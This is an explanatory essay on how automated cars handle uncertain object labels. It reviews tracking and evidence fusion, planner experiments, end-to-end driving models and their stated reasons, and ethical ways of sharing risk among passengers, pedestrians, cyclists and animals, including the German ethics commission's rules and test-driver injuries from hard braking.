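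Taş and Stiller apply this idea to objects that may not exist. In *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020), they observe that planners become overcautious when they treat every detection as equally real. Their planner responds gently to an unlikely object but keeps to a path that avoids a collision if the object is real. *Decision-Time Postponing Motion Planning for Combinatorial Uncertain Maneuvering* (2020) describes a similar approach for when another driver's intention is unclear. The planner looks for a motion that suits both possibilities, so the car doesn't have to commit to one yet.

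More information is worth waiting for only if it could change the action. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, propose a way to check this. Their software builds several plausible versions of the scene, plans a path through each, and estimates how much the car's path would improve if the true version were known. It calls a slower but more capable model only when the expected improvement is large enough. The software might therefore call that model over a slight doubt about something in the lane, but never over whether a distant object is a bin or a post.

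Slowing down doesn't help when further sensor readings add no information. For example, a car may never detect a cat beside it that is outside its sensors' view, however long it waits. Asking for help can fail too, as it did in Austin when a remote assistant gave the wrong answer about a school bus. Slowing may also change what other people do. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car that slows near a crosswalk makes a pedestrian more likely to step out. A planner that assumes the car's actions don't affect the pedestrian would miss this, and might speed up again just as the pedestrian starts to cross.

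### Letting evidence build up

More readings help only if the software combines them. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026), a paper on identifying animals in video, gives a simple method. For each label, the software multiplies the stored probability by the one from the new image, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the invented readings below, the top label keeps changing, much as it did in Tempe.

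| | Vehicle | Pedestrian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Second reading | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Third reading | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All three combined | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

"Pedestrian" is not the top label for any of the three readings, but it is clearly the most likely label overall because it is the only one that fits all three fairly well.

Multiplication can also make the software far too confident. It is valid only if the readings are independent of each other once the true label is known, but wrong labels, like repeated misses, often share a cause. Ten readings that each give 60% for a bag and 40% for a person combine to 98% for a bag. If they are one reading repeated ten times, the right figure is still 60%, and a car relying on the 98% will ease off when it should brake hard.

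A related error arises if the classifier's output already accounts for how rare people are. Suppose that 4% of unclear objects are people, and that three images are so dark that the classifier returns 4% for each. Multiplying these readings gives a probability of less than 0.01%, and the car in the example would drive on, even though the images contained no useful information. To prevent this, the software must divide out the starting probability each time, so that an uninformative image leaves the estimate unchanged.

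*Extended target tracking utilizing machine-learning software* (2023), which also deals with animals, describes a more cautious approach, in which the software moves the stored probabilities only part of the way towards each new reading. If the stored probability of a person is 0.8 and new readings have a weight of one tenth, a stray reading of 0.1 lowers the probability only to 0.73. The paper suggests giving new readings less weight the longer an object has been in view, since an animal is unlikely to change species. On a road, this could make an early mistake harder to correct, and some road users do change category, such as a cyclist who gets off to walk.

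An object's movement is also evidence about its label. *Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes a tracker that stores, for each object, a probability for every class. The tracker predicts where the object would go if it belonged to each class, then raises the probability of the classes whose predictions match the observed movement.

Suppose a car's software estimates a 20% probability that an object is a pedestrian and an 80% probability that it is a bicycle following its lane, and then measures the object moving steadily sideways at walking pace. If 60% of pedestrians in the road move like that but only 5% of bicycles do, the probability of a pedestrian rises from 20% to 75%. Uber's software did the reverse in Tempe, using the label to predict how the object would move.

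The tracking history should belong to the thing itself, whatever its label. The software can then make a forecast for each label from the same history and combine them:

chance of entering the car's path = Σ P(label) × chance of entering the path, given that label and the history

If the chance is 90% for a pedestrian with this history and 10% for a bicycle, the combined chance is 70%. If the next image looks much more like a bicycle and lowers the probability of a pedestrian to 20%, the combined chance falls to 26%, still far above the level at which the car in the worked example should brake hard. In this way, a new label adjusts the forecast without erasing what the car has already observed.

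This works only if the software links each reading to the right object. If it confuses a pedestrian with a bag blowing past, it assigns each one the other's history. Old evidence can also mislead after a sudden event, as when Cruise's software relied on a stored track that placed the injured woman beside the car. The software should therefore treat stored positions as less certain when the sensors stop confirming them, even if the label stays the same.

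## Does passing uncertainty to the planner make a system safer?

In theory, a planner that receives a probability for every label should make better choices than one that receives only the top label. A 2026 experiment that tested this found a large improvement in driving, but the simulated cars had no class probabilities to use, so the improvement must have come from something else. Some engineers hope to avoid the problem with models that turn images into motion without explicit labels.

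### One planner, two forecasts

Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, paired one planner with two programs that forecast where other road users will go. Trajectron++ works from tracking histories. HAICU, which Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues built in 2021, has the same core design but also takes in class probabilities. A third, much simpler forecast assumed everyone would keep their current speed and direction.

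For each future moment, the planner draws an ellipse that should contain the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability. It enlarges the ellipse to allow for the size of both vehicles, then keeps the car out of it. Greater uncertainty makes the ellipse larger, so the car leaves more room. The planner does not account for harm, so an uncertain label can affect it only by changing the forecast of the other vehicle's movement.

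The team tested all three forecasts in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, with other vehicles that reacted to the car. The table gives the results when the planner planned eight seconds ahead.

| Measure | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Progress relative to the recorded driver | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision (seconds) | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
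| Average position error, best of five forecasts (metres) | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Calibration error | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

With a three-second horizon, the scores were closer: 0.64, 0.72 and 0.70.

If the estimates are independent, the eight-second gap between HAICU and Trajectron++ is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. HAICU's lead over the constant-speed forecast is only about 1.2 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The differences in time to collision, the most direct measure of safety in the table, are also too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

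### Where the gain came from

The nuPlan recordings contain no class probabilities, so HAICU ran without the input meant to distinguish it from the other program. Both programs had been trained on a different dataset that includes these probabilities. Training with them may have taught HAICU to make more useful forecasts even when they are missing. But two separately trained networks can also differ by chance, and the paper reports no repeated training runs that would rule this out. A direct test would run the same trained HAICU twice, once with the full probabilities and once with only the top label.

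There is better evidence that class probabilities improve the forecasts themselves. On the dataset that includes them, HAICU's average error over three seconds was 0.63 metres, compared with 0.72 for Trajectron++. But the team did not run the planner on that dataset.

Shah and colleagues' own calibration measure doesn't support their claim that HAICU drove better because it was better calibrated. On nuPlan, HAICU and Trajectron++ had the same calibration error at eight seconds, and HAICU's was slightly worse at three seconds, 0.19 against 0.17. HAICU did better on negative log-likelihood, which penalises a forecast for giving a low probability to the place where a vehicle went. It also rewards narrow forecasts, and HAICU's were much narrower. The published figures imply that ellipses drawn from Trajectron++'s forecasts typically covered about 6.5 times the area of those drawn from HAICU's.

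The paper concludes that the quality of the whole probability distribution matters more for planning than the accuracy of the best forecast path. The comparison between the two programs fits this conclusion, but the result for the constant-speed forecast does not. That forecast assumed a standard deviation of only 14 centimetres at every future moment, although even the best of its five sampled forecasts ended about nine metres from the true position on average. Its log-likelihood was very poor, yet it scored well above Trajectron++. Many of the recorded vehicles probably kept a steady speed, in which case a crude forecast would work well even if its uncertainty estimate was poor.

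### Making the forecasts more or less certain

The team then multiplied the forecasts' variance by factors from a quarter to five. An ellipse's width is proportional to the square root of the variance. If the standard deviation is one metre, a 95% ellipse reaches about 2.4 metres from its centre. With a third of the variance it reaches 1.4 metres, and with five times the variance, 5.5 metres.

| Variance multiplied by | HAICU score | HAICU time to collision (seconds) | Trajectron++ score |
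|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.76 | 2.3 | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 | 2.4 | 0.58 |
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 2.3 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 3.2 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.8 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 2.4 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 2.0 | 0.47 |

HAICU scored best when its variance was cut to a third of the original, which Shah and colleagues take as a sign that its forecasts were too cautious. But the improvement from 0.73 to 0.77 is within the margin of error. With the original variance, HAICU scored 0.73 here but 0.79 in the main experiment, apparently with the same settings, and the paper does not explain the difference. The drop in score when the variance was at least tripled is somewhat more convincing.

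HAICU's safety margin, measured as time to collision, was greatest with the original variance, which was not the highest-scoring setting. Cutting the variance let the car make more progress but shortened the time to collision. Inflating the variance did not lengthen it, though each estimate has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.9 seconds.

The gap probably comes more from where Trajectron++ placed its ellipses than from their size. Cutting its variance to a quarter also cuts the area of its ellipses to a quarter, which removes most of the difference in size from HAICU's, yet its score rose only from 0.56 to 0.58. In one scene that the paper describes, Trajectron++ failed to forecast that a vehicle behind the car might turn right. Adjusting the variance cannot make up for a possibility that the forecast leaves out, so it would not help with a pedestrian whom the software forecasts only as a bicycle.

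### Doubt about what a thing is, and doubt about where it is

Chen and colleagues handle these two doubts separately. Their software queries a slower but more capable model when the answer could improve the car's path, and it flags an object as possibly unknown when the detector's confidence falls below 0.8, a threshold the team set using validation data. On test images with new kinds of object, it flagged 61% of the unknown ones and would have treated the other 39% as familiar.

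The detector estimates a variance for each object's location and size. On real driving data, objects with higher estimated uncertainty had larger position errors on average, although the correlation for individual objects was only about 0.4. The planner enlarges each obstacle to match its uncertainty.

To decide whether to ask for help, the software samples possible positions and computes

expected gain = average of (cost of the cautious plan − cost of the plan if the true positions were known) / cost of the cautious plan

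Suppose the cautious plan has a penalty of 100, and plans for four equally likely scenes have penalties of 100, 100, 70 and 50. The expected gain, as a fraction of the cautious plan's penalty, is (0 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.2. The software asks for help if this gain outweighs the expense and delay of asking and the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

In one simulated test, the car drove past seven vehicles and four unknown objects: two cones, a barrier and a bin. It finished in 22.4 seconds and asked for help twice. A version that asked for help every five seconds took 24.1 seconds and made four requests, while one that never asked took 25.9 seconds. In slower runs with at most two unknown objects, the new method raised the success rate by more than 6% over the next best. The new method was not always faster, and with one unknown object the fixed schedule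 did slightly better.

These gains improve efficiency more than people's safety. The unknown objects in the driving tests were all inanimate, and the cost in the formula measures how far the car departs from its intended path and how smoothly it drives, not harm. The samples also vary only an object's position, so the calculation can't assign any value to learning whether something is a bag or a person. It even penalizes asking when the answer would make the car more cautious, because a longer detour raises the cost. To protect people, the software would also need to sample possible labels and include the harm of hitting each kind of object in the cost.

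### When the measure of risk decides the action

Wongpiromsarn's scheme for ranking rules does include harm to people. The example in the March 2026 paper is a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. Somebody may step into the road by accident, and others may cross if they think the car is slowing for them. Harm is calculated as the square of the car's speed at impact.

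| Action | Chance that someone steps out | Harm if they do | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep going but move over one metre | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently has almost eight times the expected harm of keeping going, because it encourages people to cross without giving the car enough room to stop, but its worst outcome is less severe. In this example, avoiding people ranks above staying in lane, which ranks above traffic flow and comfort. If the designers accept a 0.1% chance of a collision, the best action is to keep going. If they accept less, the car should brake or move over, depending on how far they let it leave its lane. Slowing gently can be the best action if they judge by the worst case and tolerate an impact of 175 but not 225.

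Wongpiromsarn proves that the scheme never produces circular preferences, such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, and that any action that does better than the chosen one on some rule carries a greater risk on another rule that ranks no lower. Both properties help explain a decision to a regulator. But the paper contains no driving experiment, the probabilities are invented, and the uncertainty is about what pedestrians will do, not what the car has detected. Existing algorithms for finding the best path also work only with average harm and with rules whose violations add up along the route. A planner that guards against worst outcomes would need new algorithms or have to compare a short list of paths made by other software.

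### Driving models without explicit labels

An end-to-end driving model, like Tesla's, is a single trained system. In principle, it can keep evidence that an object may be a person or a bag without ever choosing between them. Tesla adopted this design for another reason. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the company had found it very hard to write human values into code.

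Wrong labels may not be the main limit on how well driving models perform. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) tested this in simulation by swapping the inputs of two models. PLUTO, a planner designed to receive the true position and type of everything nearby, scored 64.7 with that data and 61.4 with features that a second model, VAD, had learned to extract from camera images. Giving VAD the true positions and types raised its score only from 44.3 to 48.8, whereas changes to its design and training raised it to 56.4.

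Learned features can therefore be almost as useful to a planner as perfect labels. Labels may also omit information a planner can use, because adding camera images to perfect object data improved three of five planners on real-world recordings, though it gave no consistent gain in simulation.

These results come from situations much like those in the training data. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven learned driving models on pairs of simulated routes that were identical except for one unfamiliar feature. On average, success rates were 22.8% lower on the routes with the unfamiliar feature.

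Several failures look like classification errors, even though no separate classifier passed labels to a planner. When pedestrians walked along the car's lane, a model called SimLingo hit them in 87% of cases. Its written output often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. Two other models were more likely to respond correctly to animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs and crocodiles, which they often ignored or misclassified. Even without explicit labels, a network must respond differently to different things, and it can confuse them.

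Perfect labels would not have prevented all of the failures. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives the true positions of objects, always steered around a simulated construction site marked by cones and a large warning sign. When the researchers removed the cones but left the sign blocking the lane, its score fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to respond to cones rather than to a blocked lane. The models did much better when an unfamiliar object only required them to slow or stop. In those tests, the combined score of the four strongest models fell by an average of 7.2%.

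Designers also still find object information useful inside end-to-end models. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes *BevAD*, a model that beat two older ones after several intermediate training tasks were dropped but object detection was kept. In *PerceptDrive* (2026), switching off the part of the network that handles the meaning of the scene mainly worsened the model's scores for collisions and time to collision. End-to-end models can also include uncertainty. *SUPER-AD* (2025) estimates its uncertainty about what is in the scene and reports safer planning in difficult cases, although the other road users in that test did not react to the car.

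### What investigators lose

NTSB investigators could explain the Tempe crash second by second because Uber's software had recorded each label and forecast. With a single end-to-end network, investigators may have only the sensor readings and the path it chose. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the main advantage of the older, modular design is that engineers can find the faulty module. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) says companies still mostly use modular systems because of similar concerns about debugging and safety guarantees. Waymo (2026) also warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end systems. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. If nobody can work out why a car hit someone, it is much harder to tell the victim whose decision was at fault, or to check that a fix works.

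Some newer models write out their reasons before they choose a path, for example that a pedestrian is entering a crosswalk and the car should slow down. The path may not depend on the stated reason, so these reasons may not be an adequate replacement for the label record. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four such models by rewriting their reasons, for example replacing "stop to yield to the pedestrian" with a statement that the way is clear, and then letting the model choose a path. To control for changes in wording, they subtracted the change in path that a simple paraphrase caused. Reversing the meaning had little effect compared with blanking out the cameras.

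*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify which things in a scene were affecting the car and how its behaviour would change if the scene were different. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well did not tend to predict better paths, though a moderate link would be hard to detect with so few models.

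*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites contrary evidence from an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed the sensor inputs of a model called Alpamayo-R1. The model's path changed 5.3 times as much when its stated reason also changed. This is compatible with the rewriting experiment, which included the same model, because a disturbance large enough to change the reason may change the path separately, without one change causing the other. In that case, a sudden change in the stated reason could still be a useful warning while the car is driving, but investigators could not rely on the reason to explain a crash.

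They could learn more by rerunning the original recording through the same software with the pedestrian removed or replaced by a car, to see whether the path changes. That requires the company to keep the sensor data and the exact version of the software. An end-to-end model can also produce labels alongside its path, but these explain the path only if the path depends on them. In one *Fail2Drive* test, a model called TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but planned to drive into it at full speed.

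## How much caution is owed, and to whom?

A driverless car can identify everyone near it and still put some of them at too much risk. Any calculation of expected harm needs a number for how bad each possible outcome would be. The earlier worked example used 1,000 for hitting a person and 5 for braking hard at a plastic bag, which makes 200 needless stops as bad as hitting one person. Someone has to choose these numbers, and the choice is partly moral.

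### Four ways to share out risk

Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic. It could pass close to the cyclist, pass wide, or wait and pass on a bend. The table gives invented risks for the car's passenger and the cyclist. Each risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do that person.

| Path | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Total | Higher of the two | Gap |
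|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 2 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Pass wide | 6 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Pass on the bend | 11 | 11 | 22 | 11 | 0 |

A planner that minimises total harm passes close to the cyclist. It counts everyone's injuries equally, and over many journeys it should injure the fewest people. But the cyclist bears six times the passenger's risk, although only the passenger chose to ride in the vehicle.

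A planner that minimizes the risk to whoever is in most danger leaves a wide gap when passing the cyclist. But it would also impose a large extra risk on the passenger to reduce the cyclist's risk slightly, as long as the cyclist remained in more danger.

Equalising risk means passing on the bend, which is more dangerous for both people than passing wide. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a good reason not to pursue equality alone.

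The fourth approach caps the risk that the car may impose on any one person. A cap of 11 rules out passing close but allows both other paths, so the planner needs another principle to choose between them. A cap of 9 rules out all three, so the car would have to stay behind the cyclist. Caps prevent the planner from exposing someone to risk above the limit for other people's convenience, but they don't make it reduce a risk that is already below the limit.

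### A planner that combines the principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) combines all four approaches and gives less weight to risks faced by people who are responsible for the danger. The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each poses to each road user. It rules out paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better path is available, and then picks the one with the lowest value on its cost function.

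The harm estimate depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed:

change in A's speed = closing speed × B's mass / (A's mass + B's mass)

If a 2,000 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 30 mph, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 29 mph and the car's by about 1 mph. The planner converts this change into a probability of serious injury using a formula fitted to US crash records, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and people with no protection. A wrong label would distort the estimate. If the software misclassified the pedestrian as a 1,500 kg car, the calculated change would be only 17 mph, and the planner would use the version for people inside vehicles. The planner accounts for uncertainty about road users' future movements but does not account for uncertainty about their classification.

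For each path, the risk part of the cost is

w₁ × (average risk − responsibility discount) + w₂ × average gap in risk + w₃ × (worst possible harm)^γ

The first term favours low total risk, the second favours equality, and the third protects the worst-off. The third term does not account for how likely the worst collision is, so the exponent γ reduces that term's influence. If a path stays within the risk limit, the planner also weighs comfort and progress. Otherwise it weighs only risk.

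The team tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, giving the principles equal weight, and compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks recorded for each group, risks to pedestrians and cyclists were significantly lower with the ethical planner, while risks to the car were similar. But in the simulated crashes, the two planners did similar harm to pedestrians and cyclists, though there were few crashes to compare.

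Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other, according to a summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026).

In the overtaking example, suppose the worst possible harm is the same on every path and nobody gets a discount. Equal weights then give risk costs of 17 for passing close, 12 for passing wide and 11 for the bend, plus the same constant for each. On risk alone, the planner would choose the bend, although both people would be safer if the car passed wide. People also have to balance fairness against total harm, so conflict between principles is not in itself a flaw. But the outcome then depends on the weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues leave to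 a future social consensus.

The responsibility discount is the most troubling part. If a pedestrian breaks a traffic rule, the planner gives less weight to the risk to that person, though never zero. The discount is meant to be fair to people who follow the rules and to deter others from stepping out because they know the car will stop. In Tempe, it would have applied to Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing outside a crosswalk. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life. They also exclude age from the harm model, and if the discount ignores it too, a six-year-old who runs into the road would lose as much protection as an adult. The simulations did not test this principle, because the other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did.

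### Accepting slightly more risk for other people

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that a planner also has to account for how predictable the car is to others. A driverless car that cuts in from another driver's blind spot may have calculated a safe gap, but the other driver doesn't know what the car is about to do. For each pair of road users, their planner therefore estimates both the risk to the car, given its uncertainty about the other vehicle, and the risk to the other vehicle, given that driver's likely uncertainty about the car.

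The study covered 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 at merges and 65 recorded on a US highway. In each, the car minimised its own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two. Minimising the average, rather than only its own risk, raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. This hardly slowed the car, whose average distance travelled rose or fell by less than 2% in each type of scenario.

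The purely altruistic setting produced the highest overall risk. Compared with the average setting, it put the car in much more danger but did not consistently make others much safer. At T-junctions, it also reduced the distance travelled by up to 11% and left the car slightly closer to other vehicles. Ignoring the passengers' safety is therefore not a reliable way to protect everyone else.

These percentages measure the planner's estimate of risk, which it was built to minimise, not injuries or crashes. The other vehicles could not react, and the team set their drivers' uncertainty by hand. Still, the result makes it plausible that accepting slightly more risk for the car's passengers can reduce the risk to others by a larger amount. That seems fair, since the ride benefits the passengers but only exposes the people outside to risk. But passengers have a reason to prefer a car that always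 puts their safety first, so a company that made this trade-off voluntarily might lose customers to one that didn't.

### The German rules

The German transport ministry's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote rules instead of assigning weights. A former constitutional judge led its 14 members, who included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Under these rules, cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. When harm is unavoidable, a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person.

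The commission had doubts about always putting people before property. Hitting a road tanker could cause an oil spill, and damage to a power grid could black out a city, so protecting property sometimes protects people. It adopted the rule anyway because the rule was technically feasible and offered the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases. This is a sensible reason to make the rule a default, provided designers count the injuries that property damage could cause.

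In unavoidable accidents, the rules strictly prohibit distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. They also forbid sacrificing one person to save several, and people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. But programming a car to reduce the total number of injuries may be acceptable. The commission compares this to vaccination, which can harm a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who will be harmed.

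This argument works only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally. A setting that saved many passengers by slightly endangering cyclists would not qualify, because cyclists would know in advance that the added risk fell on them. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it cannot save them all. German law also leaves this open. According to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, the law bars cars from ranking lives by personal characteristics but does not explicitly bar them from comparing the number of people at risk.

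### May a car give a child more room?

A car can obey a ban on weighing lives by age and still be more careful near children, because age can affect the probability of a collision without affecting how much a life counts.

Suppose an adult and a child are each standing two metres from a car's path. An adult walking into the road at 1.5 metres per second would reach the car's path in about 1.3 seconds, while a child running at 4 metres per second would reach it in half a second. Braking at 7 m/s², the car can slow by about 21 mph in the first case but only 8 mph in the second. At 20 mph, it could stop in time for the adult but not for the child. A planner that gave equal weight to both lives would still slow down more for the child.

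The German prohibition applies to unavoidable accidents, whereas slowing down near a child is a way to avoid an accident. The rule on driving defensively supports slowing down.

Physical fragility is a harder case. The same impact may injure a small child or a frail older person more severely than a healthy adult, so a harm model that ignores age will underestimate the risk to some people. But a planner that used fragility to choose between two people would steer towards the sturdier one. By the same logic, it would steer towards a cyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, which would penalise cyclists for taking a precaution.

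A reasonable compromise is to let age and fragility affect the car's speed, because slowing down usually protects everyone nearby, but not to let them decide whom the car hits. Moving sideways is less clear-cut, because half a metre more room for a child on one pavement may mean half a metre less for an adult on the other. Giving the child more room is justified if the child is more likely to step out, but not on the grounds that a child's life is worth more. Since detectors often miss children or fail to recognise them, a car should slow down where children are likely, such as outside a school, even if it has not detected any.

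### Do animals count?

The German commission treats animals as sentient beings that deserve protection, though not with the same status as people. It says that if injury to people can be ruled out, protecting "highly developed" animals should take priority over avoiding simple property damage.

Taken literally, this would protect very few animals on a road, because even gentle braking carries some risk to passengers and following drivers. Designers need to decide what small risk to people is acceptable for an animal's sake. Using the values from the plastic bag example, suppose easing off counts as 1 and prevents nine tenths of the harm, while braking hard counts as 5 and prevents all of it. If hitting a dog counts as 20, compared with 1,000 for a person, the car should ease off whenever the chance of a dog is above about 6%. It should never brake hard for a dog, even when it is certain one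 is there, unless hitting a dog counts as more than 40.

The main argument for extending caution to animals is that they can suffer. They also can't learn traffic rules, and many have owners who would grieve for them. Caution around animals makes people safer too when the software makes mistakes. If the software labels a crawling child as a dog, a car that slows for dogs will have more time to correct the error.

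Critics can reply that there is no agreed way to weigh a dog's life against a passenger's sore neck. Sudden manoeuvres to avoid animals can also kill people. Designers who make a system protect cats have to decide about pigeons and mice, and a car that slowed for all of them would make little progress. Any list of protected animals may also reflect which ones people like.

These are good reasons to give an animal little weight, but not zero. Even a small weight would justify slowing down, or waiting a few seconds before driving away if a cat might be under the car. When a precaution is this easy, it matters little that we don't know the exact weight.

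### Treating an unknown object as a person

One simple rule is to treat an unknown object as a person until there is evidence that it is something else. This puts the burden of proof on the system that creates the danger. It would also prevent designers from treating "unknown" as "harmless", as the default setting of Autoware's stopping module does.

If the rule means braking hard for every unknown object, it can do more harm than good. The table shows the expected harm of each action, using the values from the plastic bag example.

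| Share of unknown objects that are people | Drive on | Ease off | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 20 | 50 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

In the first row, braking hard every time does five times as much expected harm as ignoring unknown objects, but in the second row it is the best action. The rule therefore makes more sense for objects that are tall enough to be a person, or that move like one, than for every piece of debris on a motorway.

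A presumption that an unidentified object is a person needs a standard for what counts as evidence against it, which the presumption of civilian status in war also lacks. A low score for "pedestrian" should not be enough to rule out a person, because the classifier may not have been trained on examples of someone pushing a handcart. Better evidence would be that the object is flat or has just blown over a fence.

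The rule's most serious limitation is that it applies only when the software classifies an object as unknown. At Tempe, Uber's software labelled Herzberg "vehicle" or "bicycle" for much of the time, and the rule would not have applied then. To cover such cases, designers would have to treat an object as unknown when its label keeps changing. The planner would also need to assume that the unknown person might cross the road, even away from a crosswalk.

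### What sudden braking costs

Some of the people harmed by false alarms work inside the cars. In late August 2026, TechCrunch reported on injury records it had obtained from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. According to Richman's (2026) summary, *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, at least 24 test drivers for Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, suffered injuries such as whiplash and sprains from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), reports 16 of the injuries at Waymo's driving contractor and up to eight at Zoox, none caused by collisions.

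Only some of these injuries came from false alarms. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes a driver in Phoenix who could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. At least two other injuries followed braking with no clear cause, and Zoox drivers described abrupt stops for debris that did not exist. But Richman reports that another driver needed 175 days off after a Waymo braked hard for children in its path. If the children were in danger, that injury resulted from a correct decision to brake, or perhaps from approaching them too fast. Some Zoox cars also stopped suddenly because the whole driving system had shut down, which is not a labeling error.

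Waymo pointed out that its cars had driven tens of millions of miles with human operators. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the miles driven. Both points are fair, and Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that injuries rose as the companies expanded and drove more test miles. But without the mileage for the same period, nobody outside the companies can calculate an injury rate. Six months off work is also a much greater harm than the "discomfort" planners usually assign to a hard stop.

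Sudden braking can also hurt people behind the car. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA had opened an investigation into Zoox after motorcyclists ran into the back of two of its cars that had braked suddenly. According to 凤凰网, the riders were injured, Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct the braking, and NHTSA closed the case after confirming that a software update had solved the problem. But Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders, the same model as in those crashes, were still braking too hard in July 2026. The update may have fixed that fault without making the cars brake smoothly.

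How hard the driverless car brakes greatly affects the risk to whoever is behind it. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 mph, and the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². The follower needs a gap of about 25 metres to avoid a collision if the driverless car brakes at 7 m/s², but only about 8 metres if it brakes at 3 m/s².

When a car brakes hard, an injury to someone following too closely is foreseeable, whoever is at fault. A company might blame the driver behind, often correctly. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The responsibility discount in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner could increase the risk of injury, because it would give less weight to the motorcyclist behind and so make the car more likely to brake hard.

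None of this shows that robotaxis are too cautious overall. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*), so at least for Waymo, any crashes from needless braking have not cancelled out the benefits. The injuries are better evidence against abrupt braking than against caution. A car that slows early and gently for something it can't classify, and brakes hard only as a last resort, keeps most of the protection that the presumption provides, with much less risk to the people inside and behind it.

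### Who should set the weights?

Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that balancing safety, efficiency and ethics is currently left mainly to designers. Companies have the data and can correct a bad setting quickly. But their customers are the passengers, so pedestrians can't put pressure on them by switching to a competitor. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid rides that feel slow or jerky.

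Geisslinger and colleagues want all road users to agree on the weights, but they also suggest that individual users might choose some settings. That is reasonable for settings that affect comfort. It would be wrong for settings that balance passengers' safety against pedestrians' safety, because passengers could then make themselves safer by putting other people at risk.

The public has the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, since almost everyone uses the roads. Paulo and Kirchmair argue for public decisions on whom cars should save, in a book discussed in the review article Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*. The public has just as strong a claim to decide how cautiously a car should drive before any such dilemma arises.

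Opinion polls are a poor way to set the numbers. Surveys that make people choose between two victims can hide a preference for treating both equally, and few people have a considered view on whether a dog should count as 20 or 40. A majority might also vote to give too little protection to cyclists or wheelchair users.

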